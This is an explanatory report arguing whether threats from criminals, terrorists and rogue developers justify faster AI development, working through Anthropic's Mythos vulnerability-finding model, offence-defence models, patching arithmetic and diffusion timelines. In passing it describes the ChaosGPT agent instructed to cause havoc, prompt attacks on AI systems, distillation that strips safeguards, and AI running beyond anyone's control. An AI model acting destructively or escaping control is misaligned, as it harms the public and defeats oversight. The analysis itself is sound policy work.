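# Defence against criminals, terrorists and rogue developers as an argument for faster AI development

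## The argument and five questions for judging it

Governments and AI companies often argue that threats from non-state actors (people or groups who do not act for a government), such as criminals, terrorists and reckless developers, are a reason to build stronger AI sooner. This report calls that the defence argument. Intelligence agencies and security firms made a similar argument for surveillance and hacking tools long before it was applied to AI. The argument has more steps than its users tend to spell out, and a person can accept the early ones without having to accept the last.

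On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic supplied an unusually complete example. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). Anthropic judged that the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities (security flaws in software) and writing exploits (working methods of using those flaws). The company kept the model off general sale but gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair their own security flaws.

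The reasoning in the announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), starts from spread. Given the pace of progress, the company wrote, "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people with no commitment to safe use. Defenders therefore need them now, and Anthropic presented the project as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. Near the end, in a paragraph about its talks with US officials, the company gave the new capabilities as one more reason for the US and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Set out line by line, the argument goes roughly like this:

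1. A frontier model can now find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human.
2. Equivalent capability will soon reach people who will not use it safely.
3. Some of those people will attack, and the damage could be severe.
4. The same capability can find and fix flaws, so it is useful to defenders too.
5. If defenders have it first, they can repair enough to come out ahead.
6. So defenders must have it first.
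7. Defenders will have it first only if the US and its allies keep a decisive lead in AI.
8. So the US and its allies must keep that lead.

Anthropic wrote most of this down, but the reader has to supply line 7. Without it, line 8 does not follow from the claims about software flaws. The full defence argument adds one more line, that developers should build faster, which Anthropic did not assert in the announcement.

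Line 1 is the safest, though people dispute how new the capability is. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) put the latest models on a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. It is testimony to a US House subcommittee by the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic and OpenAI belong. Line 2 depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, run it and remove its safeguards. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, guessed that open-weight models would catch up at bug finding in about six months. The argument would lose its urgency if the lag were ten years, but nobody would have time to repair anything if it were only ten days.

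Line 4 may hold for software and fail elsewhere. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt it for biology, where a cure takes far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. They also doubt line 5 for power grids and water systems, where operators often leave software unpatched for years because they cannot stop the machinery or because the firm that wrote the software has gone out of business. Finding a flaw in such a system before an attacker does therefore gains a defender very little.

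Line 7 looks like the weakest. An American lead over China has no obvious bearing on a ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment. The gang depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability by copying, theft, falling cost or open release, rather than on a laboratory of its own, and an American model can diffuse as well as a Chinese one. Anthropic's announcement groups criminal and state threats together, listing attacks on hospitals and schools and the cost of cybercrime (perhaps $500 billion a year) alongside operations by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. A day later, the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Anthropic's launch of Project Glasswing* (2026) welcomed the project as an answer to the same four states.

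### Three kinds of non-state actor

The plausibility of line 3 depends on who the attacker is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, grades attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation. An amateur has several days and up to $1,000. A capable professional working alone has several weeks and $10,000. Well-known criminal hacking groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations are in the same class, with about ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. Leading state groups can assign 100 people for a year with $10 million, and a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states may use 1,000 people and $1 billion. The fear behind the defence argument is that AI will give amateurs the capabilities of a criminal group, or give criminal groups those of a state.

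Non-state actors differ in money and skill, and they also differ a good deal in how easily they can be deterred. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), deterrence works on an adversary who can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change course.

Criminals mostly want money, which makes them the easiest to influence. A gang will pick another target if an attack would cost more than it could extort, and the threat of arrest or seized funds also deters it. AI can weaken both deterrents. Meserole expects automation to make attacks cheap enough that small water utilities and local governments, once hardly worth a skilled attacker's time, become worth attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace.

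Terrorists want to do harm in the service of a cause, and someone prepared to die or go to prison for it has little to fear from punishment. Their limit has usually been skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, working with little expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. For this reason Hendrycks and colleagues recommend deterrence against states and denial against terrorists: track AI chips, guard the parameters of trained models, and have AI companies detect and block misuse. (Their own term, "rogue actors", takes in small pariah states as well as terrorist groups, so their claims do not all carry over to non-state actors.)

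Rogue developers build or release dangerous AI while ignoring the safeguards others keep, though they may not intend any harm. They range from hobbyists, such as whoever set up the agent "ChaosGPT" with instructions to cause havoc (it achieved nothing), to companies with their own data centres. The law can reach a company before it releases anything, because it has an address, investors and staff who want to avoid prison. Deterrence may no longer work after release, because other people already hold copies of the model. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* also argues that sanctions, legal liability and even force may have no effect on an AI system running outside anyone's control.

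### The five questions

Five questions cover the places where the argument can break, whatever the technology.

1. Threat: can this actor do it, and will they? A model's test scores settle neither half. Better evidence comes from recorded attacks and from measurements of uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI model over what the same person could do without it.
2. Need: does defence require frontier capability, or would ordinary measures do? Experts whom the RAND team consulted rated exposed passwords and misconfigured systems as openings that even amateurs could use to steal AI companies' secrets. A stronger AI model is not the obvious cure for an exposed password.
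3. Balance: whom does the capability favour once both sides have it? The usual measure is the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that finds offence already favoured in biosecurity, with AI perhaps tilting things further. For cybersecurity, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the direction unclear.
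4. Head start: do defenders have the capability before attackers have an equivalent one, and does protection reach the targets in time? The second half is easy to forget. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that optimistic results about defence assume companies will actually invest in it. If the attacker spends something and the defender nothing, the attacker gains, however good the tools on offer.
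5. Side effects: does building the capability create, leak or speed up the danger? After Anthropic announced Mythos, Platformer observed that the incentive to steal the company's model had gone up sharply, and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's remark that one private firm now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software.

The eight lines above leave out side effects. They treat the defender's model only as protection, although it is also a new source of danger. The questions also interact. A capability that favours attackers in the long run might still be worth having early if defenders can permanently fix most of the weaknesses during their head start. If the answer on need is "no", the threat is just as real, but a cheaper remedy will do.

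### Four conclusions

People draw at least four different policies from the same threat, often in the same speech:

- use existing AI for defence
- restrict who gets dangerous capabilities
- stay ahead of others
- speed up the frontier

Restricting access doesn't require a new model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) treats restriction as differential access, in which a developer assesses what a model offers attackers and defenders, then decides who may use what. A country can stay ahead of its rivals by slowing them down or guarding its own secrets, as well as by developing AI faster. Speeding up the frontier means bringing more capable AI into the world sooner, regardless of who leads.

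Results from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, show how much the first and last policies differ. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, AI found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted across 54 million lines of code, and patched 61 per cent. Meserole reports that in the same year researchers at UC Berkeley used the leading models to find 15 zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the people who maintained the software. This is good evidence for using the AI of 2025 in defence. The case for building the next model sooner also requires evidence that it would add more for defenders than for attackers, that defenders would have it first, and that it would fill a gap left by today's models. The contest tested none of these. It had no attackers, and nobody had to install the patches on systems in use, such as a hospital's.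 If anything, the gap between 77 and 61 per cent suggests that repair was already lagging behind discovery.

A supporter of acceleration can fairly reply that somebody had to build the models of 2025, and that defenders are better off because they did. Whether building them sooner would have been better still depends on whether attackers would also have got the capabilities sooner. If attackers copy a capability from the leading developer a year after release, and that developer finishes six months earlier, attackers also get it six months earlier and defenders still have a year. But if another developer, careless or hostile, will make the capability available to attackers on a fixed date whatever the leader does, finishing six months earlier gives defenders six more months.

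The case for speed depends heavily on where attackers get their capability, and the evidence on that is mixed. Platformer stressed that Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvements that every other laboratory is also pursuing, which suggests that others would develop similar skill on their own. But Meserole warned Congress about adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copies its abilities without its safeguards. If attackers depend on distillation, how soon they gain new abilities depends on how fast the leading developer advances.

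*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a broader objection to speed. It argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, because it raises a range of risks for everyone. On this view, racing might be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but that certainty is implausible, and a state can influence its opponent through deterrence and cooperation. Terrorism is an odd reason to race in any case, because all nations have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe. That shared interest makes the terrorist threat one of the better reasons for Washington and Beijing to work together.

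### The case for the argument

The best general case for faster development starts from dual-use tools, which serve for both protection and attack and which nobody can uninvent. *Asymmetry by Design* gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a system to expose its weak points. Owners can use the results to repair the system, but intruders can use them to break in. If a careful developer declines to build such a program, the flaws remain (one that Mythos found in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old), and somebody less careful builds it later, when only attackers will have it.

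Collective restraint might avoid this, but Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because nobody can verify a treaty. Anthropic was founded on a similar judgement. Platformer summarises its founding thesis as the idea that a safety-focused laboratory should be the first to encounter the most dangerous capabilities and then lead in containing them. The same article calls the premise of Glasswing, that protection from dangerous models requires building them first, "deeply uncomfortable".

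All this is a strong argument against permanently refusing such tools, but a much weaker one for hurrying, unless a careless rival really is close behind.

### Threat inflation and the rhetoric of a race

The general suspicion about the argument is that the people who make it gain money or power from it. Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for attempts by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) took that definition from Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall and applied it to US warnings about cyberattack. Officials often said that outsiders "probed" Pentagon computers hundreds of thousands of times a day, which Brito and Watkins compared to trying doorknobs. They described a "cyber-industrial complex" that sold security to the government and stirred up demand for it.

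Their most useful observation is about the campaign for the Iraq War. By speaking of "weapons of mass destruction", the Bush administration combined the grave but unlikely danger of an Iraqi nuclear bomb with the likelier but far smaller danger of chemical and biological weapons. Speakers can easily do the same with the defence argument, by describing a single threat as frequent as petty cybercrime and as severe as an engineered plague.

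*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), replied that contractors were chasing cyber budgets, but that researchers had been discussing the problems long before the contractors arrived, and that a problem can be real even if someone makes money from it. The post added that if strangers try your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. That seems right. When a speaker stands to gain from a claim, there is reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, but that evidence still has to be examined.

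Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, distinguishes threat inflation, which is knowing exaggeration, from threat emphasis, in which the speaker sincerely believes the danger is massive and appeals to fear to get action. An observer who doesn't know the speaker's intentions may be unable to tell the two apart, and sincere alarm can also get out of control. Rosenberg also describes linkage, which means tying a threat to something one already wanted. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration and its allies passed a large school and university funding bill as the National Defense Education Act. Linkage can produce good policy. But an official who understates a danger suffers more for the mistake than one who overstates it, and hardly anyone has a strong incentive to deflate a threat, so most errors are overstatements.

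Most of the work on AI rhetoric concerns rivalry with China, which has often been invoked to support other policy goals. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a researcher says, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The article reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. (Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and figures in the story.) *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames the arms-race framing for a "deregulation sacrifice" in domestic policy. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the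 future of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that the race to AGI is in practice mostly between American companies.

Those companies also accuse one another. Soon after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Anthropic was using fear to market Mythos (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor and has faced a similar accusation himself. According to Transformer, he told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

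## When more capability helps defenders more than attackers

Military theorists were studying whether a capability favours attackers or defenders once both sides have it before AI existed, and decades before anyone applied the question to software.

### From armies to software

Robert Jervis, the American political scientist who started this line of theory in 1978, argued that if conquering land is easier than holding it, each state has more to fear from its neighbours and more reason to strike first. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defined the balance as the amount an attacker has to spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on the forces holding it. If it takes a $3 million army to beat a $1 million army, the balance is 3 to 1 and the defender has the advantage.

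Many people think software reverses this. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reports that scholars lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage, but have argued about it for decades without agreeing. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Money is the obvious measure, but estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million. Some scholars look instead at damage, weak countries' new ability to threaten strong ones, or the inconvenience of remembering many passwords. Lohn doubts that a single balance is worth defining, and thinks it is more useful to ask which way a new technology shifts it.

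Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that older definitions treat the balance as a fixed ratio of spending. If $3 million just beats $1 million, a fixed ratio implies that $6 million just beats $2 million, and there is no reason to believe that. For example, half a wall along a border does little because attackers can walk round the end of it, so a whole wall is worth far more than twice as much. Doubling both sides' budgets can therefore change who wins, even though the ratio stays the same. France built its Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and the German army went round it in 1940.

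AI has a similar effect here to giving both sides a bigger budget. A tool that finds flaws ten times faster helps each side roughly as much as ten times as many researchers would.

### The turn from attack to defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software starts with a fixed number of flaws, N. An attacker and a defender both search at random, and one unit of effort turns up one flaw on average. The attacker gets a usable zero-day whenever he finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If the attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, the expected number of zero-days is

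A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side has run out of flaws to find. A is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results for a system with 10 flaws and for one with 1,000:

| Effort on each side | Zero-days, 10 flaws | Zero-days, 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
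| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 0 | 250 |
| 900 | 0 | 90 |

At first, the two sides search at random and mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once each side has found half the flaws, extra effort by both leaves the attacker with fewer zero-days, because more of the flaws the attacker finds are ones the defender has found too. This shift happens at an effort of 5 in the small system and 500 in the large one.

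This curve depends on three stated assumptions. What one side finds has no correlation with what the other finds, nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and discoveries rise in proportion to effort until the flaws run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions in an appendix and concluded that the basic mechanism survives reasonable changes to them. Correlation helps the defender, and they thought that highly optimised tools might overlap more in what they find than human researchers do. The assumption about new flaws matters most in the long run, because a company that ships flawed code faster than anyone can check it never reaches the part of the curve where more capability favours the defender. The curve also assumes, without stating it, that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it.

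The same pattern turns up in their model of a ground invasion, and they give four conditions that are together enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point stops the attack there.
- With enough investment, he can fully cover every weak point.
- With less, he leaves some of them open.
- An attacker who gets through nowhere gains nothing overall.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Every interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship can't surround itself completely with interceptors because they would get in one another's way. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile and one in five misses, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. So adding missiles and interceptors in equal numbers favours the attacker at every scale.

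The curve supports a reasonable argument for acceleration. If software is now on the rising side, faster progress by both attackers and defenders shortens the time spent around the peak, where attackers do best. But the curve has to fall eventually, and defenders have to survive until it does. In the large system above, the number of zero-days available to the attacker grows from 5 to 250 before it starts to shrink. A criminal gang also stays dangerous long after the peak. With an effort of only 10, against a defender who has found 900 of the 1,000 flaws, it can still expect to find one that the defender missed, which may be all it needs.

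### Few flaws or many

The point at which more capability starts to help defenders more than attackers depends on how many flaws software contains, and nobody knows how many there are. Dan Geer, then head of information security at In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, made the question famous in a speech at the Black Hat security conference in 2014. He proposed that the US government buy every flaw on the market, at ten times what any other buyer would pay, and publish them so that software makers could fix them. Geer said that this made sense only if flaws were sparse. If flaws are dense, each fix leaves attackers with about as many options as before.

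Eric Rescorla made the pessimistic case in 2005. As Garfinkel and Dafoe report his argument, an attacker is unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds, so defenders' searches barely reduce the number of flaws available to attackers, and more searching by everyone strongly favours attack. Their own model supports this conclusion at low levels of effort but contradicts it at high ones. The security writer Bruce Schneier took a position in between. He wrote in 2014 that flaws are plentiful but some are much easier to find than others, so different people keep finding the same ones, and tools that remove a whole class of easy flaws can greatly improve security.

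One way to test this is to measure how often two parties find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, took about 200 zero-days that a private group of exploit developers had collected between 2002 and 2016 and checked how many somebody else had since found and made public. CyberScoop gives the results as 0.87 per cent after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. The average zero-day survived for 6.9 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautioned that the collection was small and possibly untypical, and that the study measured how often secret flaws become public. Such a count leaves out discoveries that spy agencies or gangs keep secret.

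Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found much higher figures the same year in *Taking Stock*. They examined records of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system, and counted how often separate people had reported the same flaw. They put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent within a year. For Android it was about 20 per cent within 90 days, more than twenty times the RAND figure for the same interval.

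The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. The RAND collection came from specialists who profited from finding flaws others would miss, whereas public bug reports include many that plenty of people could notice. The higher rate is probably the better guide for defence against ordinary criminals, who have good reason to use the easiest flaw available. Neither study covers attackers and defenders running similar AI models over the same code. Their findings ought to overlap more in that case, so a defender who runs the model first should remove more of the attackers' options than these rates suggest.

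### From discovery to protection

Even a defender who finds a flaw first has protected nobody until users install a patch. As a rough illustration with invented figures:

protection = share of flaws found × share of those patched × share of users who install the patch

If an AI model finds 80 per cent of the flaws in a piece of software, maintainers patch 60 per cent of those and 70 per cent of users install the patches, the average user is protected against 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 34 per cent, of the flaws. A better model that finds 95 per cent of the flaws raises this to 40 per cent. With the old model, getting 95 per cent of users to install the patches raises it to 46 per cent, and patching 95 per cent of the flaws found instead raises it to 53 per cent.

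This is generous to the better model, because it lets maintainers patch 60 per cent of a longer list in the same time. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 flaws and that maintainers can repair 80 a month, whatever the length of the list. The share of users who install patches stays at 70 per cent. Protection at the end of the head start then looks like this:

| Head start | Model finds 800 flaws | Model finds 950 flaws | Model finds 800, repairs twice as fast |
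|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17% | 17% | 34% |
| 6 months | 34% | 34% | 56% |
| 12 months | 56% | 67% | 56% |

With three or six months, the stronger model adds nothing, because the maintainers haven't finished the first model's list. They finish it after ten months, and only then do the extra 150 discoveries start to count. In general, a better flaw-finder stops being useful once it has found more than people can repair before attackers catch up. The last column shows what would help sooner, which is a model that writes and tests good patches. That could be a reason to want a more capable model, but it is a different reason from the one people usually give. (Actual patch counts from Project Glasswing come later.)

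The calculations leave out some things that would help defenders, such as repairing the most dangerous flaws first. They also leave out the fact that a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who don't install it may end up worse off than before.

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. In their model, new flaws appear at random, defenders take time to notice each one, known flaws wait in a queue for repair, and every attacker using a flaw draws in others. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the defenders' rate of discovery and their spare capacity for repair. For a fixed total budget, the best policy is to make the discovery rate and the spare repair capacity equal.

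They also show that AI can make security worse even when it improves attack and defence by the same factor. In an invented example, each attacker attracts newcomers at a rate of 5 a week and attackers leave at a rate of 3, so the crowd grows at a rate of 2, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 4. If AI quadruples the rates of recruitment and discovery but not departure, the crowd's growth rate rises to 17 and the discovery rate to only 16. If the departure rate also quadrupled, growth would be 8 and defenders would keep their lead, so the result depends on exactly what AI speeds up. The runaway totals also depend on the crowd growing without limit. In a second version, where interest in each flaw fades, the expected number of attacks stays finite.

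### How long a head start lasts

The length of the head start therefore matters, and it depends largely on the cost of training a model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe how better chips and training methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given standard. As a result, more people can afford the old standard, and everyone, including the biggest spender, can train a better model for the same money. The leaders may therefore stay ahead indefinitely while each capability still reaches nearly everybody eventually.

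Suppose the cost of a given capability halves every six months, and the leading laboratory spends 100 times as much on training as a follower. The follower can match the leader's current capability once the cost has fallen by a factor of 100, which takes between six and seven halvings, or about 40 months. If the cost halves every three months instead, the leader's head start is about 20 months.

The head start defenders get depends on what makes progress faster. It grows if the leader spends more and nobody copies the result, but shrinks if progress comes from better methods that everyone soon learns.

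Most attackers wait for an open-weight model, so the relevant follower is the best-funded developer that releases one. If that developer spends a tenth as much as the leader, the 40 months become 20 and the 20 become 10. Theft or distillation can shorten these times further. Alex Stamos's guess for finding bugs, about six months, is shorter than any of these figures.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between two possible targets for policy. One is the frontier, which keeps moving and which only a few very rich organisations can reach at any moment. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, which becomes cheaper to reach every year however far ahead the leaders go. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until governments had to watch anyone with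 a large enough plot of soil. She therefore disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who would try to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists permanently. She expects that the attempt would fail, and would require intolerable surveillance in the meantime.

Toner's alternative is to use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to see what is coming and prepare. Some of the preparation uses the new AI, but much of it doesn't, such as training the people who run critical infrastructure, planning how to recover from a major attack, or stockpiling protective equipment for an epidemic. She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying open release and by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner, neither of which requires faster frontier AI development. She allows only that using a newer model to protect against an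 older one can work to some extent in some cases.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) defend a related approach, reducing the expected harm from a capability however widely it has spread. They argue that controlling who builds and gets AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that it obstructs good uses along with bad ones.

Toner acknowledges weaknesses in her plan. Several threats may arrive together, and infrastructure operators may be very hard to reform. Someone may also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would eliminate the buffer for that capability without warning. A country that wants a long buffer should probably start the slow parts of the plan now, before it knows which model will make them urgent.

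### Building protective tools first

Another response is to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up the ones that protect against them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development. The reasoning is that even if people will eventually build everything, it matters a lot whether the vaccine comes before or after the pathogen.

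Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a version of this argument in 2023 under the name d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He was responding to people who wanted to accelerate technology in general. He shares their enthusiasm for technology but wants to prioritise technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air against disease, or software whose makers can prove that it lacks certain flaws. He also prefers tools that people can use without handing power to a central authority.

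This principle only partly supports the defence argument. Its supporters accept that the threat is real and even share the enthusiasm for building, but a general-purpose model that helps everyone do everything fits the principle poorly. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, applies the same principle by recommending funding for AI research that specifically favours cyber defence.

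The practical objection is that nobody can neatly separate technologies that help defenders from those that help attackers. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, regard most advanced AI as neutral, with its effect depending on how people develop, deploy and control it. The same system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. Withers points out, in support of the other side, that the best coding models have been the most capable general-purpose models, or descendants of them, rather than models trained only on code. The quickest way to get an excellent tool for writing patches may therefore be to build a stronger general model, which can also write exploits.

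This limits d/acc but doesn't defeat it. Money, engineers and computing time can still go into repair, safer programming languages and automatic updates, using whatever models exist. In the arithmetic above, these raise the share of flaws that are patched and the share of patches that are installed. Attackers get little from them. For example, a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind is almost useless to someone trying to break into it.

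### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Lohn made the most thorough attempt to work out whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyberspace. He collected nine classic arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, then asked how AI might change each one. Defenders, for example, build and observe their own networks, and an attacker may have to get past many defences. But an attacker needs only one success and can choose when and whom to strike, while a defender has to keep everything running. Lohn also examined 48 broader claims about cyber conflict. He listed 44 expected effects of AI but found no overall winner. He expects AI to strengthen some advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged, and he presents the individual judgements as preliminary.

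Two of the effects he describes bear directly on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises him as saying that AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complicated ones, but will also help them design products with fewer weaknesses. The first effect raises N and the second lowers it. For example, a company that uses AI to check its code can lose any resulting gain in security if it also uses AI to write ten times as much code.

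The relative speed of intrusion and detection may matter more than the number of attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) examines attackers who must get past a series of defences before anyone detects them. It finds that small changes in this relative speed are equivalent to exponential changes in the number of attacks. For example, if one attack in ten gets past each of five barriers, one in 100,000 gets past them all. If faster tools let one in five past each barrier, one in 3,125 gets past them all, as if there were 32 times as many attacks. Defenders can partly control the pace by requiring human approval for risky actions, slowing down large transfers or locking accounts, and attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

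In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches on a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams got identical machines with flaws in them, and each team had 15 minutes to protect its own machine while trying to break into the other's. Each team had two AI agents, one for attack and one for defence, and all the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

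The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of cases, while the attacking agents broke in 28.3 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference. But some patches broke the service, and some came too late or missed other flaws. When Balassone and colleagues counted only cases in which the agent patched a flaw and the service stayed up throughout, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 per cent. When they also required that no attacker got in, it fell to 15.2 per cent. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' success rate.

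Balassone and colleagues read this as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers. That seems fair, but with only 46 team results, the study could have missed quite a large difference. The contest also gave defenders an advantage, since they had full administrative control of their machine from the start while attackers had only a network address. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's agents would do. The way the defenders' lead disappeared will probably hold up better than the scores, because it is easier to score well on fixing a system when the repaired system doesn't also have to work.

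### When attackers pull ahead

Offence most commonly outpaces defence when weak points multiply faster than anyone can cover them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study this problem for attacks on AI systems themselves, such as prompts that trick a model into misbehaving. They prove that defenders will eventually cover every possible attack if the list of attacks is finite, testers always have some minimum chance of finding each one, and repairs work and stay in place. The time required depends little on the length of the list. By their formula, with a 5 per cent chance of finding each attack in any round of testing, 231 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure of covering 1,000 attacks, and 277 are enough for 10,000.

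If the list of possible attacks keeps growing, defenders will eventually cover any particular attack, but there may always be another they haven't covered yet, and a persistent attacker only needs to find that one. Majumdar and Chavan also find that faster repair can shorten break-ins without making them less likely. This helps a lot against a ransomware gang that needs days inside a network, but very little against an attacker who needs a minute.

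Cost can favour attackers even when both sides use the same model. Withers points out that the most powerful AI now needs a lot of computing power each time it runs. Suppose a system has 10,000 components, each costs $100 to examine, and one in every hundred has a serious flaw. The defender pays $1 million to check everything, while an attacker can expect to find a flaw after spending about $10,000. A defender who makes software for millions of customers is better placed, since one check protects all of them. An organisation that runs unusual systems nobody else will check is in the worst position. Attackers also have less to lose when AI makes mistakes. A defensive agent can cause an outage by shutting down the wrong server, while a criminal whose agent fails can usually try another victim.

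In some fields, even a better model offers no good defence. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable system may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one (biology is covered in a separate section). They add that a lead matters less as a field approaches a ceiling on performance. Once the follower's model is nearly as good as any model can be, the leader has little advantage left to use for defence, and safety depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

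## Biological terrorism and the growth of US biodefence after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people. The federal government responded with a very large biodefence programme. Part of the money bought vaccines and drugs, and part paid more scientists to work with dangerous agents. Before the attacks, the best evidence of what terrorists could do with biological weapons had come from Japan.

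### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in Russia, Germany and the United States. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reports one leader's estimate that the cult was worth about $1.5 billion. It made money from donations, expensive courses, a computer business, restaurants, illegal drugs and extortion. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse, and he set out to cause one after the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election.

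The Japanese authorities mostly investigated Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons, because those had killed people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues later investigated the cult's biological weapons work by interviewing senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, describes their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but no human casualties are known. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain, and that even if it had, several other obstacles would probably have stopped it.

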